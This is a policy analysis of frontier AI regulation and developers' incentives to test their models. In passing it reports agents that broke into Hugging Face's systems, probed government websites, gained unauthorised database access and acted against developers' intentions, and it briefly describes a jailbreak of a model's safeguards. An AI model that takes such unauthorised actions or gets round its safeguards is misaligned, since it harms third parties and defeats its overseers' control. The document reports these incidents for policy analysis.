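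They compare recent calls for more evidence with statements that opponents of regulation made about tobacco in 1965 and climate change in 1990. They add that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show that the evidence on AI is as strong as the evidence on smoking was in 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

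Narayanan and Kapoor offer a precedent in which early restrictions were the mistake. The US government once limited exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later government decisions undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Neither example settles what to do about AI, since people chose both after they knew how they had turned out.

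#### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is the distinction between "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and "process" rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban on some kind of model, but it is also a reason to require developers to register their models and report incidents, because these requirements give governments better evidence.

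Suppose, hypothetically, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. A registration rule that costs $10 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of the catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. A ban that costs $10 billion a year has to lower it by 10 percentage points. A government with only a vague idea of the risk could reasonably adopt the registration rule but hesitate over the ban. However, registration lowers the risk only if someone acts on the information.

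Critics fear that process rules will lead to more burdensome ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence produced by the process rules persuaded lawmakers. But their point about bias applies here too, because developers will report most fully on the harms they find easiest to measure.

The two sides are closer on disclosure than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help however AI develops. California took this approach with SB 53. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law aims to ease the evidence dilemma by producing more evidence for later policies. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments should restrict models before serious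 harm occurs.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known general argument against treating AI as exceptional. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products with them, and both from the much slower process of organisations changing how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to produce clear productivity gains, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

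AI use may be similarly widespread but light. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Organisations are especially slow to adopt complex models where mistakes are dangerous, for good reason. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks come mainly from its use and that its large effects will take decades, which would give society time to adapt.

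The argument that AI diffuses slowly is strong for harms that depend on institutions, such as a hospital relying on a faulty model, but it does not work for attackers, who can use a new model on the day they get it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their 2026 essay that attackers do not have to go through slow organisational adoption. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks that had built up since September. AI developers also adopt their own models quickly, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects slow diffusion for advanced AI altogether, and objects to giving risks low priority because they are "speculative".

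Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of a catastrophe in which a model acts against its users' intentions "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help answer the question. Since then, Singer and colleagues report, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. These incidents fall far short of a catastrophe, but they make it harder to argue that the risk is zero.

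#### Resilience

To address misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They would protect the targets of attacks rather than restrict models, for instance by improving security in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic biological material. These defences work whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed one or no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a precedent the automated tools that have long been far better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made them a standard part of security work.

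Events in 2026 support part of this case. The UK agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. But in October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Because the fixes revealed the flaws they repaired, defenders will have to deliver fixes faster or keep them secret for longer.

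Resilience also has to be built before it can protect anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little about it. Their best argument for resilience is that if open models are only months behind, restricting the leading ones can delay a danger but not prevent it. A delay of several months is still valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, which was the purpose of giving selected partners early access to Mythos Preview.

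Narayanan and Kapoor view AI as a normal technology, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they write that policymakers will have to react quickly to effects nobody can foresee. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they replied in 2026, also considers AI unpredictable, and concludes from this that governments need extraordinary powers to keep dangerous products off the market.

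### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that if safety depends mainly on how people use a model, testing the model alone cannot show that it is safe. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the danger lies in the web page behind the link, which the model never processes. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, so the main defences have to lie outside the model.

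*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that developers have to decide case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

AI agents weaken the phishing argument somewhat. An attacker can hide the purpose of a single email, but to have a model take over a whole network, they have to let it see most of the attack. This gives the model, or a filter that monitors it, far more context to judge by. The attacker can still pretend to be a security tester with the owner's permission.

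The argument is weakest for harm that no user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and expected their reasoning to apply less strongly to other failures. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but reports that early versions took a few problematic actions on their own. The company also warns that its current methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems. A model's surroundings still affect how much damage it can do, but its tendency to act this way comes largely from its training.

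Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on testing has held up well. They wanted testers to give early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do, and to stop asking whether anyone could misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. AISI used its tests of Mythos Preview to give this kind of warning.

### The word "frontier" and present harms

Some critics object to treating "frontier" AI as a subject for policy. After the British government held its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece attacking the "frontier model" agenda. It said the policy debate increasingly looked like "safety washing", in which companies and politicians use talk of safety to improve their image. It also objected to the prominence of Elon Musk, whom it accused of ignoring safety engineers at his own companies.

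A related worry is that attention to future catastrophes comes at the expense of people AI already harms. Xavier, drawing on Bengio and colleagues, lists scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent among the harms that have already appeared, and notes that there is limited data on how common they are. Criminals don't need a frontier model for most of these crimes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as discrimination, job losses and the decline of the free press matter far more than future catastrophes.

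The critics can point to the US testing framework as a good example. According to a Politico report that Semafor cites, it would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. Yet many of the attackers the UK agency described in November were using cheap open models.

There is less evidence that the focus on frontier models has crowded out other laws. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, US state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them. The "normal technology" argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes, according to the legal review site Jotwell. Frontier models also matter to people who will never use one, because open models gain similar abilities within months, so testing frontier models helps show what cheap ones will soon be able to do.

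### Can one body license frontier AI?

The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States, and some people want a similar licence for frontier models. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ball argued that AI is too general for this. In his view, a single regulator could hardly cover all the risks of a general-purpose model, which include hacking and biological weapons. The regulator would also face political pressure from both AI companies and groups opposed to AI, and it would hold too much power over a technology that affects the entire economy. He prefers transparency about the most serious risks, specialised government testing and private organisations that check developers' claims. Ball wrote this while at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and has since joined OpenAI, which a licensing system would affect.

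His point about scope is a strong argument against a licence that certifies a model as safe for every purpose. The Food and Drug Administration approves even medicines only for particular conditions, though doctors may then prescribe them for others. Banks, hospitals and airlines also have their own regulators, who can judge how a model performs in a particular job.

The argument is weaker against a licence that covers only a few severe dangers. The White House framework, though not a licence, shows that a government can examine frontier models for one kind of risk. Developers submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and the tests cover only cybersecurity. A licensing body with a similarly narrow task would not need expertise in everything AI can do. It would still have to decide in advance which dangers to test for, and a general-purpose model may have a dangerous ability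 that the tests don't cover.

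## Why developers gain from rigorous assessment, and where the incentive falls short

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw before release can fix it, restrict the model or at least prepare for trouble. If it misses the flaw, it may face lawsuits, lose customers or have a government shut the model down. Many people therefore expect companies to assess their models rigorously out of self-interest. How rigorously they do so depends largely on how much of the damage from a failure falls on them rather than on others.

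### What an extra month of testing is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra month of testing costs a developer $200 million, and that what it learns lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm from 5% to 2%. The expected harm falls by 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million, so the testing is worth more to society than it costs. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the testing saves it $30 million, so it skips the extra month.

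Now suppose a failure would also cost the developer $7 billion in lost business. It stands to lose $8 billion in total, so the test saves it $240 million and is worth running. In general, a developer gains from a test if:

(p₀ − p₁) × (s·H + B) > C

Here p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a failure without and with the test, H is the harm from a failure, s is the share of that harm the developer bears, B is the business it would lose, and C is the cost of the test. In the example, the test pays for itself only if the developer has at least about $6.7 billion at stake. If the developer had no business to lose, it would have to bear at least two thirds of the harm to have that much at stake.

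The developer loses money only if someone connects the failure to its model. If half the failures go untraced, the expected saving drops from $240 million to $120 million, and the developer skips the test again. The saving disappears entirely if the developer runs the test but ignores the result, because the chance of a failure stays at 5%.

### What raises the developer's share

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to other people. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their allegations included that the company had cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. If courts accept rushed testing as evidence of negligence, careful testing will also help developers defend themselves in court.

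In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors in that case knew whom to sue and could list the books, but the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and a court may decide that the attacker alone is to blame.

Insurers could reward careful testing with lower premiums. In the example, a policy that covered the full $10 billion should cost $300 million less after the test, a saving greater than the cost of the test. Actual cover is far smaller. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was lower. On a $300 million policy, the fair discount would be $9 million. In November, the newspaper reported that insurers including Great American and WR Berkley had asked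 US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

Insurers have good reason to be wary of frontier AI, because they cannot yet list the events they would be covering. Carpenter and colleagues, who propose using underwriters to estimate AI risks, compare frontier AI with a new drug that might damage the liver. An insurer may not know how often the drug will do so, but it knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs. It took over a century to develop the medical vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems needed to count side effects.

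Customers can punish a company by leaving it. Euronews (2026) reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's Claude after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War on February 28, 2026. But those users objected to a contract, and most customers cannot judge how well a company tests for biological risk. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in its accounts, but it gains little from one that is less useful to terrorists. Customers may also dislike the precautions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users found the model's safeguards too broad. It adds that keeping customers' data for 30 days, which the company does to investigate attacks on the safeguards, harms its relations with customers.

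A developer has the strongest incentive to assess a model rigorously when its own systems are at risk, because it bears that damage even if no court or regulator holds it responsible. Anthropic held its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview for this reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, saw kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, and paused access. The company then used those failures to write new tests.

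Developers have spent heavily on this kind of protection since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

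This spending also protects outsiders, since an agent that cannot leave a company's network cannot attack anyone else's. It does much less against misuse, because a criminal who uses a released model to attack a hospital does no damage to the developer's servers.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Governments can also make a failure more damaging for a developer. The US government did this abruptly in June 2026, when an order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for almost three weeks.

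On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else.

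At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The directive cited national security but did not explain the specific concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

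The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the finding was. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government held that the technique gave Fable the abilities of the more dangerous Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

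Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Security expert Alex Stamos said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

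The finding did carry some risk, however. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that Fable could be made to write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use them to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can use them as a starting point. The law firm Steptoe notes that in one case the model showed how to exploit a flaw. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order. He denied that the order was related to the company's earlier disputes with the administration.

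On June 26, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations. It withdrew the order on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it maintained that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work.

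After this, every developer knows that a flaw in its safeguards can get its best product ordered off the market within days. That gives developers a reason to assess their models better only if better assessment makes such an order less likely. Before the launch, Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private testers. More testing might have found Amazon's technique first. But Anthropic suspects that no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak, in which case there would always be some narrow weakness for someone else to find.

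In the formula, the order raised the amount at stake but may have barely changed the difference between p₀ and p₁. A developer that knew in advance which findings would lead to an order could test for them. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be set out in law and based on technical facts.

### What assessment bought Anthropic

Assessment can also give a company better choices. After tests revealed Mythos Preview's hacking skills, Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. Its other options were to release the model to the public or keep it to itself.

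This programme, Project Glasswing, let the partners start repairing their software before attackers had a comparable tool, and let Anthropic learn about the model and develop safeguards for the next generation. Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public two months later. The restricted release also advertised how powerful the company's models had become, so in this case caution may have helped it commercially.

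Another invented example shows how much such information can be worth. A new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A general release earns $1 billion, but also costs the company $8 billion if the model is dangerous. A restricted release earns $100 million and is safe either way. Without a test, a general release loses $600 million on average, so the company restricts the model and earns $100 million. With a perfectly accurate test, the company restricts the model only if it is dangerous, and earns $820 million on average. The test is therefore worth $720 million, all of it from generally releasing safe models that the company would otherwise have restricted.

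If a dangerous release would cost the company only $1 billion, because other people bear the rest of the harm, the company can release the model untested and earn $800 million on average. The same test is then worth only $20 million to the company. In both cases, real tests are worth less than perfect ones because they are better at proving a model dangerous than proving it safe.

### Competition

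*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyses the effect of competition using a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. Here e is enmity, or how much the teams hate losing to each other.

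Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the other team gains by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. It can do this whenever the leader's safety level is above 0.3, so the leader has to stay at or below that level, which leaves at least a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, lowering the chance of disaster to 40%. The other team then expects 0.3 from losing (half of 0.6) and could get no more than that by overtaking.

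Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. Information about capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win.

In the model, the winner takes everything, whereas several AI companies now share the market. But even ordinary competition can lead a developer to skip the extra month of testing. If the delay also sends $100 million of sales to rivals, the total cost rises to $300 million, more than the $240 million the test saves. If every developer waited for the same month, none would lose those sales, and the test would save each of them more than it cost. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave for a more capable model.

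Competition can also encourage caution, because customers can leave after a failure only if another company offers something similar. In the example, the developer would not lose the $7 billion of business if it had no rivals.

### Harms larger than the company

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) describes another gap. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it treats any larger harm as if it only equaled the company's assets. As a result, it takes too little care, even if courts always find it liable. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since the premiums would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

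According to Euronews, investors valued Anthropic at about $800 billion in April 2026, on par with OpenAI. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $4 trillion, and a $200 million precaution would lower its probability by 0.01 percentage points. The precaution would be worth $400 million to society, but at most $80 million to a company that can lose no more than $800 billion.

The real gap is probably wider, because a company's market value depends mostly on investors' expectations of future profits, and much of that value would vanish after a catastrophe, before victims could claim it. The threat of lawsuits and lost business can therefore give a developer enough reason to prevent a harm of a few billion dollars, but this incentive is weakest for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent.

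### Penalties for candour

A test may also reveal something the developer would rather not know. Suppose the extra month of testing has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the company has to report, and the report leads to restrictions that cost it $1 billion. The company would have avoided those restrictions if it had skipped the extra testing. The expected penalty of $100 million again raises the total cost of the test to $300 million and makes it unprofitable. Internal test results can also hurt a company in court, because they may show that it knew of a danger.

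Safety frameworks can themselves give developers a reason not to conclude that a model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, if the company found that a model had crossed a high capability threshold, it would have needed very expensive protections or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, relays the company's concern that this gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold. The evidence is often ambiguous enough to allow either conclusion. For example, Anthropic's judgement of whether a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research came to depend largely on the impressions of its own staff.

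The June order may also have made outside researchers less candid. After Amazon reported a flaw, the government's response shut down a product of a company Amazon had invested in. Axios reports a wider concern that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Researchers who cannot predict what will happen if they report a finding may keep it to themselves.

### Why companies should disclose, in theory

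Economic theory also gives a reason for optimism. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why companies may voluntarily reveal even unflattering information.

Imagine five developers whose models deserve safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume that every model scores the average of 50. The developer with 90 gains by publishing. Customers then assume that the other four models average 40, so the developers with 70 and 50 publish too. The remaining two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Customers can then work out that the last model scores 10. Economists call this process unravelling.

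Developers gain from publishing assessment results only if customers know the results exist, can check them, and care about them. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions well. If a developer that scored 10 can claim 90 undetected, customers learn nothing from such claims, and a developer that really scored 90 gains nothing by publishing. Customers also can't tell a company that hides a bad result from one that never ran the test, so a company can protect itself by not testing. The dangers that matter most to the public often fall on people who are not customers, and customers may not pay to avoid them.

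Outside checks could restore part of the incentive. For example, government and private testers examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, which makes Anthropic's claims about them more credible. But developers still decide how much access most private testers get, and can end the arrangement.

### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a good test of these theories because the company has explained in detail why it changed the policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. The version that replaced them on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

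Competition was the main reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry.

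Some promises explicitly depend on competitors. If Anthropic is developing a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no rival will soon develop a comparable one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant rivals can already make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply.

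The race model predicts this, but the earlier policy also had some success. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy pushed it to develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it could introduce the full set of protections at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. On the stricter protections planned for later models, however, Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic kept the less costly precautions and made its commitment to the more demanding ones depend on what others did.

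Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a clause let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They think being honest about such limits is better than leaving in place a commitment the company would not follow. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

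To compensate, Anthropic now publishes reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Williams and Freund welcome both but note that Anthropic sets the goals, judges the results and decides what to leave out, while independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. The rules also change often. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

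### Pauses and the call for shared standards

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training while their rivals continued in the summer of 2026, although the race model would also predict that no company would do this. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

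Anthropic's position was less clear. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them during an AISI test.

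In late September, OpenAI paused training again after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses. The company later said the September pause had "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

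These pauses show that developers sometimes slow down despite competition. But each followed an embarrassing incident, when the developers' own systems and reputations were at risk and both companies were preparing to go public. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

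OpenAI has since asked for something similar in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published on November 30 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and the company. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, the essay proposes requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. Shared standards would prevent more cautious companies from falling behind, and OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable rules. It has also promised to work on voluntary standards with other developers, with or without government support.

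This proposal addresses the competition problem, since a month of testing puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must do the same. The proposed measure is weaker. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is closely related to the loss in scaling laws, so it also cannot be used to tell when a model acquires a particular dangerous ability. Companies would also have to measure it on the same text for the figures to be comparable. OpenAI plans to publish its own progress on this measure. If the race model is right, publishing capability figures without binding standards could intensify the race.

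### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside assessors depend partly on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According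 to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies stated that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, including a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

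OpenAI has published no details of the violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, even from people with good intentions. But other employees cannot check the reasons for the dismissals either, so even if OpenAI's account is accurate, they may decide it is safer to tell outside evaluators less.

### Independent gradings of developers

Several outside organisations grade developers' safety practices, which could help customers and investors reward careful companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published grades from a panel of experts. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' risk management at about the same time.

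| Developer | Future of Life Institute grade | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead in all the gradings, and every company had a long way to go. The differences between companies suggest that competition does not force all of them down to the same level. The Future of Life Institute found that only three of the seven companies it graded, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. If unravelling worked well in this market, the other four would have found silence too damaging.

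The grades predate the events of 2026 and rest mostly on what companies publish or choose to tell the graders. A company can improve its grade by writing a better policy, even if its staff don't follow it. A company that reports an embarrassing test result may look worse than one that never ran the test.

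## Why governments want to see into AI development, and how they can

The public expects governments to act if something goes wrong, but governments often know little more about AI companies than outside graders do. By the time a developer announces a model, the developer's staff may have used it for weeks, and they know far more about how it behaves than the announcement contains.

### What governments cannot see

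Developers decide well in advance which models to train and how much computing power to use, and they seldom announce these plans. Even after a model is trained, outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power it took, although many laws use that figure to determine which models they cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, cites Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, which put only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10^26 calculations, the usual threshold in US state laws. Newer models have probably passed it too, but developers rarely publish the figures needed to confirm this.

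Governments know even less about models that companies don't release. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, so a government that watched only public releases would have had no reason to look at it.

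Governments receive a selection of developers' test results. A system card contains the results a developer chose to report, usually as summaries. The developer has the full records, including failed runs, disputed scores and any tests it left out.

Developers also know about near misses, in which a model breaks its limits but does little or no damage. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users. A government that hears only about the worst incidents cannot tell how often models come close to causing one.

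### What better information is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a government could gain from knowing more about a model. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing $30 billion in harm, and restricting it would prevent the harm but cost society $2 billion in lost benefits. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $3 billion, so a government with no further information should restrict the model, even though it is probably safe.

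Now the government can test the model first. The test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The government restricts the model only if the test flags it.

| Model | Test result | Chance | Decision | Cost in this case | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Flagged | 8% | Restrict | $2 billion | $0.16 billion |
| Dangerous | Passed | 2% | Allow | $30 billion | $0.60 billion |
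| Safe | Flagged | 9% | Restrict | $2 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Safe | Passed | 81% | Allow | $0 | $0 |

The test lowers the expected cost from $2 billion to $0.94 billion, so it is worth up to $1.06 billion to the government. The whole gain comes from restricting fewer models. With the test, the government pays for a restriction only 17% of the time, which saves $1.66 billion on average, but dangerous models that the test misses cost it an average of $0.6 billion. People who dislike regulation therefore also have a reason to want governments to be well informed.

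A poor test, however, is worth nothing because it would not change the government's decision. If the test caught only 40% of dangerous models, a model that passed would still have a 6.9% chance of being dangerous, for an expected harm of about $2.07 billion. The government should then restrict even a model that passes. In this example, the test is useful only if it catches more than about 42% of dangerous models. Evaluations that use weak tools or small budgets could easily fall below such a level.

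Information also has to reach someone who can act on it. The example assumes that the government has the power to restrict a model, which most of the laws described below don't give it. A government without that power can still warn likely targets, tell hospitals to update their software or write better laws later, but these responses may prevent less harm.

### Where the main rules stand

Of three similar state laws, California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) was the first to take effect, on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York has opened registration for developers under its RAISE Act (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), and the Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July. The table shows where the laws stood in early December 2026.

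| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent checks | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used them | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Optional, with similar disclosure | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Annual audit, starting in 2028 | Yes |
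| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026, under the Act's timetable | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | Yes, mainly through a separate EU directive |
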